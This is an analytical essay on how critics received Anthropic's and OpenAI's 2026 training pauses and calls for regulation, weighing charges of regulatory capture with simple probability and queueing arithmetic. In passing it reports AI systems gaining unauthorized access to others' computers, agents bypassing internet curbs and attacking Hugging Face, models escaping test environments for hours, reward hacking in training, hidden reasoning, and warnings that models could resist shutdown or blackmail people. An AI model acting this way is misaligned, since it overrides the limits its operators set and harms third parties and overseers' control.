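On 31 August Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during tests, it stopped outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly stopped internal ones. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train. Gizmodo reported that the post gave no date for resuming outside evaluations. The post now says they have resumed, so Anthropic may have updated it. Most of the reinforcement learning had also resumed, though some risky environments were still paused pending manual review.

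This pause came with demands. Anthropic wrote that everyone would be better off if AI companies quickly adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". It added that pacing across the field would require coordination between government and industry. A law or a voluntary agreement might fit that description. Either would restrain competitors, so this was more than a narrow request, but Anthropic had not yet proposed a rule that a legislator could vote on.

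The next day, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quoted this call for pacing and reported that the company had moved staff to security work. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic with OpenAI on 2 September and explained how training can reward a model for cheating. The coverage focused on how the two companies had lost control of their models and how they were responding. If anyone prominent accused Anthropic of trying to slow its rivals, the accusation had little influence on the coverage.

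Anthropic had met more suspicion on 4 June, when it called for a coordinated global slowdown without announcing a pause of its own. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, immediately asked whether the company wanted to freeze the industry to keep its lead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). He thought a freeze would certainly help Anthropic remain the leading seller of AI to businesses. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days earlier, and another analyst, Rob Enderle, thought it was advertising its progress to investors.

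Anthropic's pause may have made its August request easier to believe. But critics may not have noticed the request, which took up one sentence in a long technical post mostly about security, whereas the June post was about slowing down.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI paused much more of its work in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause affected internal use as well as training. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

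On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, so people who followed the news would have connected these decisions with that demand even if OpenAI did not repeat it. Even so, the press mostly treated them as the result of a failure. The Associated Press headline in September was *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later vowed never to "stifle" AI. He was rejecting a slowdown in general, which did not require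 doubting OpenAI's motives.

### Which accusations were most common?

Critics can accuse a lab that pauses of seeking protection from rivals, seeking publicity, hiding a failure such as a chip shortage or a technical plateau, or being negligent. The table groups exaggeration with publicity, though LeCun's remark shows that someone can exaggerate sincerely.

| Pause | Protection from rivals | Publicity or exaggeration | Hidden failure | Negligence |
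|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April | Sacks, Thompson | Metzger, LeCun, Groves | Thompson, on computing power | None known |
| OpenAI's internal model, July | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| OpenAI's training, August | None known | None known | None known | Axios, on whether caution would last |
| Anthropic's training and tests, August | None known | None known | None known | Press coverage of lost control |
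| OpenAI's training and release, September | None known | None known | None known | Press coverage of lost control |

In April, most critics accused Anthropic of seeking publicity or exaggerating. From August, the main complaint about both companies was negligence. Even in April, only a minority of critics thought Anthropic was protecting itself from rivals, and if Small was right about what Sacks meant, only Thompson clearly thought so.

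The change probably has a lot to do with what the companies were announcing. A lab that says its model is too powerful to release also tells customers that it has the most powerful model. Critics had less reason to suspect a publicity stunt when companies said that their models had broken into other people's computers, because few companies would want to advertise that they had lost control of their product. Critics could also make a simpler complaint, because Anthropic itself admitted "a failure of operational security".

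### What happens when nobody knows about a pause?

Some of Anthropic's pauses escaped criticism because the company kept them quiet. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the pause, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. It described these measures in the post of 31 August.

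While Anthropic's freeze on its environments was secret, nobody could accuse the company of using it to protect its market, but the freeze also couldn't persuade anyone that the company was sincere. Disclosing it in April, when critics were calling Mythos a publicity stunt, might have helped, because a company seeking attention would be unlikely to spend a month on repairs that customers would never see. Disclosure might also have hurt, because Anthropic would have had to admit that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

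A secret pause also gives other developers no warning. When OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three cases of unauthorized access. OpenAI could have repaired its systems just as well in private, but Anthropic might then have taken longer to discover its own problem.

### Did leaving out the demand make the difference?

These cases can't answer that, because security failures forced most of the pauses. In the earlier example, a reader thought that there was a 30 percent chance that a lab was sincere, and a voluntary pause raised this to 63 percent. Now suppose that the lab's models have just broken into another company. A sincere lab would stop training 95 percent of the time, but a self-interested one would also stop 80 percent of the time, because it would fear lawsuits and more break-ins. (These figures are invented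 too.)

3/7 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 0.51

With those odds, the chance of sincerity rises only to 34 percent. Almost any company would have made the pause, so the lab gets little credit for it, and nobody needs a hidden motive such as market protection to explain it. Critics might therefore have ignored the moat reading even if OpenAI had demanded a licensing law in its August post.

The withholding of Mythos is the only one of these cases that wasn't forced by a break-in or escape, and the only one that clearly drew the moat reading. One case can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that the other pauses avoided that reading at least as much because they followed security failures as because they came without a call for binding rules. The companies' reputations may matter too. Critics had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for months, while Altman had told the Senate in 2025 that requiring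 government approval would be disastrous.

The absence of known accusations is also weak evidence, because few named people commented on each pause. Suppose one commentator in five would accuse a lab of protecting its market, and a reader finds five commentators who formed their views independently. The chance that none of them makes the accusation is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The reader would need at least 14 commentators for the chance of finding no accusation to fall below 5 percent. Even then, the reader would miss accusations made in a private meeting with a legislator or in a post on X that no journalist reported.

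## How were slowdowns paired with a call for binding rules received?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an essay that announced a delay to a training run and asked for a law. This is the clearest case of a pause combined with a call for binding rules. Within hours, critics accused the company of trying to hold back its competitors, but many of them had made up their minds earlier. AI companies and their employees had been calling for a slowdown since June, at first without stopping any of their own work.

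### Calls without a pause

In its 4 June report *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. It asked the world's leading labs to slow their research or pause it temporarily, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic wanted every frontier lab to join the pause, outsiders to be able to verify it, and governments around the world to support it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* compared the necessary coordination to a nuclear accord. Anthropic doubted that every lab would keep its word, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a lab that secretly continued would gain a great deal.

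A pause that needs every frontier lab's consent is hard for one lab to use against the others, because a rival can refuse any terms that would leave it behind. It might still hurt companies below the frontier if it applied to them and they had no part in negotiating it. Commentators paid more attention to the timing. Fudan University and The Executive Brief both pointed out that Anthropic had announced its confidential filing for a share offering that same week. Anthropic had given nothing up, so readers had no loss to weigh against the money it hoped to raise.

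On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a slowdown. It appears to be the petition that Altman later said OpenAI had helped to word. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, objected that the companies could just stop.

Few of the signers could have given that order, but Sinofsky's objection does apply to executives who support such a letter. It is harder to answer than an accusation of greed because it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. A factory owner can sincerely want a pollution law while refusing to be the only one in town who pays for filters, though he would be more convincing if he installed one.

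### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September, three weeks after announcing that it had paused some training, OpenAI published an essay by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Lehane called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four bills then pending in California, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*.

The newsletter compared OpenAI to the meatpackers of 1906. The large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it let them sell to Europe again, and when Congress strengthened the law, they mainly fought over who would pay. They won that fight, so taxpayers paid the inspectors, and smaller competitors had to meet the same federal requirements. A company can therefore want a rule that serves the public and also profit from it. Whether the comparison fits OpenAI depends on who would pay for the checks and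 which small companies would have to comply, and a general call for regulation leaves both open. OpenAI took more of a risk by endorsing particular bills, though, than Altman did in 2023, when he supported a licence that no legislature was about to create.

Malone News begins its account of "eight days in September" on the 3rd, when two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence, then turns to a resignation at Anthropic and then to Lehane's essay. OpenAI had announced its pause more than two weeks before this account begins. One newsletter is weak evidence, but three weeks may be long enough for readers to treat a pause and a demand as separate events. If so, the pause can do little to make the demand believable.

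### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been greatly accelerating the development of new AI since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers.

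His plan, published on 12 September, had three steps. The first was to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wanted government support for this because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

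The step Anthropic took alone reduced its privacy somewhat but did not slow it down. It had described its training pauses twelve days earlier, in the technical post of 31 August, so readers of the essay could easily have missed them.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To a suspicious reader, this sounds like a plan to protect Anthropic's position. A defender would say that this is the purpose of a collective agreement, since everyone slows down equally and nobody loses customers by being careful. Both are describing the same arrangement, which suits companies already ahead and is much less attractive to those trying to catch up.

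He noted in the essay that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture, but he didn't concede that the accusation had any merit. Forehand and Grier's experiment suggests that he would have done better to admit the benefit to Anthropic openly. His remark about commercial advantage came close to doing so, though he presented the advantage as a selling point.

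A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company might release a model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. This was consistent with Amodei's essay, which said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, but it would have puzzled anyone who had heard only that he wanted the industry to slow down.

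### Who objected, and what did they stand to lose?

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, accepted that Amodei might have some benevolent intentions but argued that established companies would gain from onerous rules because new ones couldn't afford to comply.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) also argued from motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for audits while saying nothing about product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. An audit has a fixed cost, but liability grows with what a product can do, so it would cost Anthropic a lot. This argument is better than the usual one about greed because it rests on Amodei's choice of the cheaper of two rules. The piece also predicted that a company seeking protection from competitors would keep avoiding the subject of liability.

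The table sets these critics beside others whose objections have already come up.

| Critic | Stake | Objection | Motive or effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Venture investor and presidential adviser | The leading labs can slow down without new rules | Mostly motive |
| Bill Gurley | Venture investor | A slowdown arranged by the leaders could preserve their lead | Effect |
| Gavin Baker | Investor | The proposals would be good for Anthropic's business | Effect; he thinks Amodei is sincere |
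| Nick Frosst of Cohere | Competes with the leading labs | A privately arranged slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage | Effect |
| David Bellamy | Works on an open model about six months behind | The owner of the strongest model would dominate during a freeze | Effect |
| Alvaro Bedoya | No obvious commercial stake; former competition regulator | Companies locked out of a market can only sell themselves or close | Effect |
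| The American Conservative | Political magazine | Rules would crush new companies | Effect |
| Townhall | Political site | Anthropic wants the rules that cost it least | Both |

Most of the critics objected to the proposal's effect. Frosst and Bellamy had the most to lose, but their complaints would be just as serious if Amodei's motives were entirely good. Their interest is a reason to check their claims about the market, which anyone can do by reading a proposal's terms. Bedoya's objection deserves particular attention because he doesn't appear to gain from it.

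Frosst and Bellamy were also objecting to a freeze or to a slowdown that the labs arranged among themselves. A law might partly meet their concern, because Congress would have to hear from companies like theirs before passing one, though they might lose the argument there.

### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who now chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, addressed the difference between a pause and a demand more directly than anyone else. On 13 September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission, and that slowing down without conditions would "buy goodwill for the next conversation". If they made their preferred regulation a condition,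 he wrote, it would look like blackmail, and he would conclude that they had been seeking regulatory capture all along, or staging something for the election season.

According to Sacks, demanding binding rules would turn a responsible decision to slow down into an attempt at regulatory capture. He already disliked Anthropic, so he is a poor guide to what most people thought. But his dislike applies to both of the cases he was comparing, which involved the same companies and the same slowdown, with and without the demand.

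It's less clear that Sacks would have kept his side of the bargain. In April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without asking for a binding rule, he reportedly still accused it of regulatory capture. Even his September post gave selfish reasons for the labs to slow down. A damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous legal claims, and after the Hugging Face attack their customers wanted more predictable models. That is a milder charge, since markets are supposed to make companies improve safety to avoid lawsuits and keep customers. It seems that Sacks suspects the labs of self-interest with or without a demand for binding rules, and that the demand changes which kind he suspects.

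His advice also had a practical problem. He told the two men that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and in the same post told them to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in the way of a cartel. But antitrust law restricts the sort of agreement in which two leading companies limit what they build, which is why Amodei had asked for the government's help. Each company could legally slow down alone, but without an agreement neither would know whether the other would follow.

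### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In November Anthropic did slow down alone, and then it asked for a law in the same essay.

According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was delaying pretraining "primarily" to gain time for security and alignment, which leaves room for other reasons. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal.

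According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller experiments for the next model were continuing during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

Amodei proposed basing a law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Freedom Bunker reported that he compared the speed limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic itself waited 14 days, and he wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

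One X user promptly retitled the essay "We Must Regulate My Competition" in a parody in which Amodei explained that he wanted competitors to slow down enough for Anthropic to stay ahead. Hot Air reprinted the joke the next day in a column that told readers they could not be cynical enough.

Brivael Le Pogam, the startup founder who complained that the rules would let incumbents shut out competitors, also raised a less quoted objection. He pointed out that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would be able to shut it down. This objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives or market share, and would apply even if no AI lab sought a profit.

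Another joke contrasted Google, which was "potentially" achieving recursive self-improvement, with Amodei, who was asking the government to stop it. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and said it ranked first on an index of coding agents, as Freedom Bunker noted. So Anthropic asked for a limit on the rate of progress twelve days after a rival claimed to have passed Anthropic on one measure. If Google was ahead overall, a wait that applied to the leader would have affected Google first. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but not a strong one, because Amodei had been asking for such limits since September.

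The suspicion that the delay was meant to protect the lab's market came mostly from opinion columns, political sites and posts on X rather than news reports. Neither the Associated Press story that WPXI carried nor Daily Sabah presented the delay as an attack on competitors, so someone who got the news from an agency report might never have encountered that interpretation.

A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal of their own, for flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers implies that a rival's support for a restriction is some evidence, and here that support makes it less likely that Anthropic wanted a law in order to get ahead of OpenAI. It doesn't address Sacks's view that the two leaders wanted to keep everyone else out. Support from Cohere or from Bellamy's institute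 would have been much better evidence against that view, but neither seems to have offered any.

### Does it matter that Anthropic would make others wait longer?

Anthropic asked Congress for a much longer wait than the one it had adopted, and it was willing to accept the longer wait itself if its American rivals did too. Without that condition in view, the company may seem to want others to make the bigger sacrifice.

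How much the short wait costs depends on how much the newest model speeds up research, as in the earlier example of a 75-day wait. If it makes researchers *s* times as fast as the previous model does, a wait of *d* days costs them:

loss = d − d/s

| Effect of the newest model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent faster (s = 1.25) | 2.8 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
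| Twice as fast (s = 2) | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

If the speed-up is 25 percent, the voluntary wait sets Anthropic back less than three days. A lab that cared only about its market could easily accept that delay for a good headline, so the wait is weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere. The pretraining delay is far better evidence, because Anthropic would still lose 28 days, ten times as much, even if the smaller experiments recovered a third of the six weeks.

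Adopting the full 60-day wait alone would set Anthropic back 12 days at a 25 percent speed-up, which is unpleasant but hardly ruinous. At the higher speed-up, it would lose a month on every new frontier model, and a rival only a few months behind could overtake it after two or three models. If a sincere lab believed the higher figure, it would have good reason to wait only briefly until a law bound everyone, but it would have less of an excuse if it believed the lower one.

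The same formula is a problem for some critics. Anyone who thinks that recursive self-improvement is mostly hype must think that *s* is close to 1. In that case a waiting period would hardly hold anyone back, so it couldn't do much to protect a company from competition. The paperwork might still burden smaller companies, and so might an agency that kept extending the wait. But a critic who says both that the danger is imaginary and that the speed limit would cripple Anthropic's rivals has to explain what the limit would stop those rivals from doing.

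Anthropic could have made the gap look better by promising to extend its wait as soon as its main rivals adopted the same longer wait. It would have lost nothing if they refused, and if they accepted, the promise would have shown that Anthropic had been telling the truth about why it waited only 14 days.

### The prospectus of 26 October

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put the delay in pretraining at more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). None of the news reports about this disclosure mentions a request to lawmakers or competitors.

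The comparison with November works best if both disclosures concerned the same delay, and there are reasons to think they did. Each described a delay in pretraining a frontier model to protect its weights, and the reported lengths, six weeks and more than a month, are consistent.

The dates are harder to reconcile. Anthropic filed the prospectus in October, before the run that Amodei described was due to begin. It could have decided by then to move the start from November to January, and a lawyer could fairly have called that a delay. But NDTV carried a report that Anthropic had paused training for more than a month, which suggests that the delay was already under way or over. The reasons also differ slightly, since Amodei cited alignment as well as protecting the weights. Two separate delays would total more than ten weeks. A single delay seems somewhat more likely, because mentioning an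 earlier one would have strengthened Amodei's case and the reports of 30 November mention only one.

The October disclosure was received very differently. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* focused on Anthropic's warnings that its models could resist shutdown, blackmail people or help someone build a weapon. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. He worried that Anthropic would go too fast, which is nearly the opposite of suspecting that it wanted everyone to go slowly. The Associated Press story *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News, also emphasized catastrophes.

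The blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic's S-1 filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi took the filing to mean that Anthropic would let evaluators in but would not limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry did.

Nobody prominent seems to have called the October delay an attempt to hold back competitors. That month, The American Conservative accused Amodei of building a cartel, but it based the accusation on the regulation he had requested in September. This is what one would expect if people react to the demand for regulation and not to the pause.

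It isn't proof, because far fewer people can have noticed the October delay. Anthropic disclosed it among 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing, and reporters had more alarming things to cover. The same filing disclosed that four models had escaped from their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Critics had a simpler complaint to make, as they had with the summer pauses. Investors can also sue a company that leaves its problems out of a prospectus, so readers have little reason to suspect a hidden purpose when it lists them. Amodei, by contrast, chose to write his essay and wanted people to read it.

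### How did supporters answer the accusation?

Amodei's main reply, that voluntary measures can't bind every company, is one that a lab in search of a moat could also give.

He had a better answer on liability. In September, Townhall had taken his silence on it as a sign of his motives. In the November essay, he wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability law, and that a company that obeyed an AI law should still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. He also said states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas. thezvi quoted both passages and strongly agreed with them.

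These concessions could be expensive for Anthropic. If it wanted rules to protect itself, it would presumably want them to shield it from lawsuits and to replace many state laws with one federal law. So the essay counts against at least the argument from liability.

The draft bill that Anthropic had given to members of Congress is evidence to the contrary. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to a list of criticisms that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, published before the November essay. Amodei may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the bill may have been a compromise that Anthropic thought Congress might pass, while the essay described what he would prefer. Legislators could learn from the next bill which position the company will lobby for.

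thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts Amodei's reply to Calvin. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company something, including the delay of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its dispute with the Pentagon, and its gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He accepted that a critic could think of an ulterior motive for each. thezvi didn't regard any of them as a nefarious scheme, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic's hand in several cases.

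A long list of decisions helps only if a critic needs a different ulterior motive to explain each one, because the combined explanation becomes less plausible with each added motive. If one motive explains most of the nine decisions, such as a wish to look responsible to customers and recruits, the ninth adds little to the first. Amodei has endorsed part of that explanation. He wrote in November that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, because this pushes other labs to copy it.

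Calvin's list also included a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei wrote more cautiously in the November essay that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, though its lead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes this will want to stay ahead *because* he is worried about the danger, so proof that Anthropic wanted to keep its lead would not show that it was insincere. It would still give a competitor good reason to worry, since a company that considers its own success a safety measure may find it easy to justify rules that hold others back.

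### The listing, old hostility and the calendar

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its listing, and many people linked this to the essay that followed, though the link could work in more than one way.

One suspicion is that Anthropic talks about danger to sell shares, because it makes the product sound powerful. The prospectus would have been the obvious place to do this, but thezvi found that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible there. Another suspicion is that Anthropic waited until it had the money before asking for a law that might reduce its profits. But Amodei had called for regulation of the whole frontier in September, so investors had some warning.

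According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. Amodei then asked Congress to limit how fast that work could go. Either he was prepared to slow the company's main project, or he didn't expect Congress to act.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the essay, WPXI reported. A critic could cite the rise as evidence that investors expected a law to protect their profits, but it is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and could have moved for many reasons. Congress hadn't passed anything, and investors had already read in the prospectus about a delay.

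Earlier hostility toward Anthropic makes the reaction to the November essay even harder to interpret. In May 2025 Sacks said on a podcast that the company had a pattern of exaggerating legitimate concerns, and that "there is an agenda here". Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Sacks accused it that October of a regulatory capture strategy that relied on "fear-mongering". The government went further in 2026. It blacklisted Anthropic in March over national security, and in June it barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, which led Anthropic to take them offline, according to Fortune (2026).

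The day after the November essay, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collected 18 months of Sacks's statements and presented him as a prophet. Readers who already agreed with him would have been suspicious of the pause even without the demand for a law. Measuring the demand's effect would require finding people who trusted Anthropic until it asked for the law, and none of the critics named here seems to have been one.

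The timing gave critics a reason for suspicion at every stage. The September essay came out less than two months before the midterm elections, so Sacks could call the whole thing an election-season operation. By 30 November the elections were over, but critics could point to the share offering instead.

Timing also determined whether people heard about the pause and the demand together. Anthropic called for a slowdown in June without pausing, described a pause in August and demanded rules twelve days later, and did both at once in November. Critics accused it of protecting its market in June, September and November, whether or not the demand came with a pause. Six weeks of delay evidently did not prevent this. The delay may have persuaded some people who would otherwise have joined the critics, but they would have had little reason to post about it.

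## Does asking only for independent testing avoid the charge?

Anthropic asked for more than testing each time it called for a slowdown in 2026, so the resulting accusations don't show how people would treat a lab that paused and asked only for testing. In the invented example above, a paused lab that made a narrow request had an 84 percent chance of being sincere, compared with 58 percent for one that demanded binding rules. A real request for "independent testing" may earn less trust than the example suggests, because people use the phrase for three requests that would affect competitors very differently.

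A lab may simply let outsiders test its own models. For example, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told a House committee that Anthropic took part in testing with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, before it released models, and kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" them (Clark, 2025).

A lab may instead ask for a law that requires every large developer to submit to tests. This request is narrow too, because competitors could still release a model that did badly on the tests. If the law also lets the government block a model that fails, "approval" is a better word for it than "testing".

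### A light law in California

California's SB 53 is weaker than a compulsory testing law. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires the reports and plans described earlier, protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The largest developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any, and no official can stop them from releasing a model.

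Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Amodei gave the company's reasons in his June 2026 policy essay. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real problem. Disclosure would give legislators the evidence to write a more precise law later.

A few weeks after Newsom signed the bill, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that the company's lobbying threatened American AI startups. Anthropic has answered such accusations by saying that the laws it supported exempt smaller developers. Amodei also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

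The point about exemptions is a good answer for SB 53, because the law's thresholds spare most startups. Sacks had a stronger argument about state laws in general, since a company might cope with one light law but struggle with dozens of different ones. He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that a single federal rulebook would be better than a patchwork of state laws. But if other states copied California's exemptions, as New York did, the patchwork would mostly burden Anthropic and its largest competitors.

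Complying with SB 53 also seems easy. thezvi noticed that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for the law alongside its own safety policy, and concluded that the company would submit one document to the state and keep another "for real". If a developer can satisfy the law by writing a second document, the law does little to keep rivals out, though it may not constrain Anthropic much either.

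So a request that couldn't restrain anyone still drew the accusation. Sacks is only one critic, and he has his own interests. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* lists SpaceX among his investments, and SpaceX is now one of Anthropic's main competitors in AI. But he was the White House's AI adviser when he made the accusation, so Anthropic could hardly ignore it.

### The June proposal

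About nine months after endorsing SB 53, Anthropic asked for government approval of frontier models. Amodei's June essay compared them to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they carry passengers. Every model above a compute threshold would be tested in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in any of them, the government could block or reverse its release.

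Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four areas and guard against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that came with the essay would require each covered developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. Because a developer might look for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed that someone rate the evaluators and assign them to companies.

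Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. A suspicious reader could also point to the order of events, because a lab that wanted protection from competitors might ask for disclosure first, gain a reputation for moderation, and then ask for a veto over new models.

Amodei's explanation is that the evidence had changed. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had proved that AI models mattered to national security, so disclosure was no longer enough. That argument is convenient for Anthropic, which built Mythos, but the White House took the model seriously too. The sequence fits a patient plan and an honest change of mind about equally well. Either way, it gives people a reason to ask what a lab that says it wants only testing will want next.

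### Would a testing body create a queue?

That summer, Hassabis published a milder plan for a standards body with voluntary reviews. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. Altman, by contrast, proposed an international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios reported that the forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

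Sacks rejected the FINRA model in August, in remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes at length and from which Fortune took the phrase "DMV for AI". He said that Amodei and Hassabis were both behind the idea, and that the "self" in "self-regulatory organization" was "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He thought the proposal repackaged what Amodei had always wanted, an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. He predicted that models would wait in line, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

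The complaint about waiting in line deserves a calculation. Suppose one team tests every frontier model, each test takes 10 days, and developers submit models at random times. If *u* is the share of the year that the team is busy, the average wait before a test begins is:

wait = 10 days × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

With 18 models a year, the team is busy about half the time and the average wait is 5 days. With 33 models a year, it is busy about 90 percent of the time and the wait rises to 47 days. Sacks is right that an overworked agency could cause long delays, even if each test is quick. But hiring a second team would cut the 47-day wait to a few days at most, so the delay depends more on the agency's budget than on testing itself.

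A queue for testing would delay Anthropic's models along with everyone else's. It would protect Anthropic's market only if the big labs could skip ahead, or if smaller companies ran out of money while they waited. Nobody would have to wait under a law that required testing but let developers release their models before it was finished.

Sacks therefore objects mainly to approval, and Hassabis had proposed to start with voluntary reviews, which are weaker. Sacks objected anyway because he expected the reviews to turn into approval. That is a fair prediction, since Hassabis allowed that they might become mandatory. So a lab that leaves the veto out of its request won't satisfy a critic who expects someone to add it later.

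In November, Sacks gave a reason for opposing approval that was unrelated to market protection. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports his prediction that regulators would block a model's release until its developer dealt with their complaints about "disinformation". Amodei's four areas would formally rule this out, but someone who doubts that officials would keep to them would still prefer testing without a veto.

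### Can the testers be independent of the labs?

When a lab asks for testing without a veto, people also ask who the testers are. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, he named METR as an example. The next day Sacks told him and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent. According to Townhall, he also told them to stop pretending that they needed the same evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier. Olson reported that sceptics in the industry considered METR a "non-starter for competitors" because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

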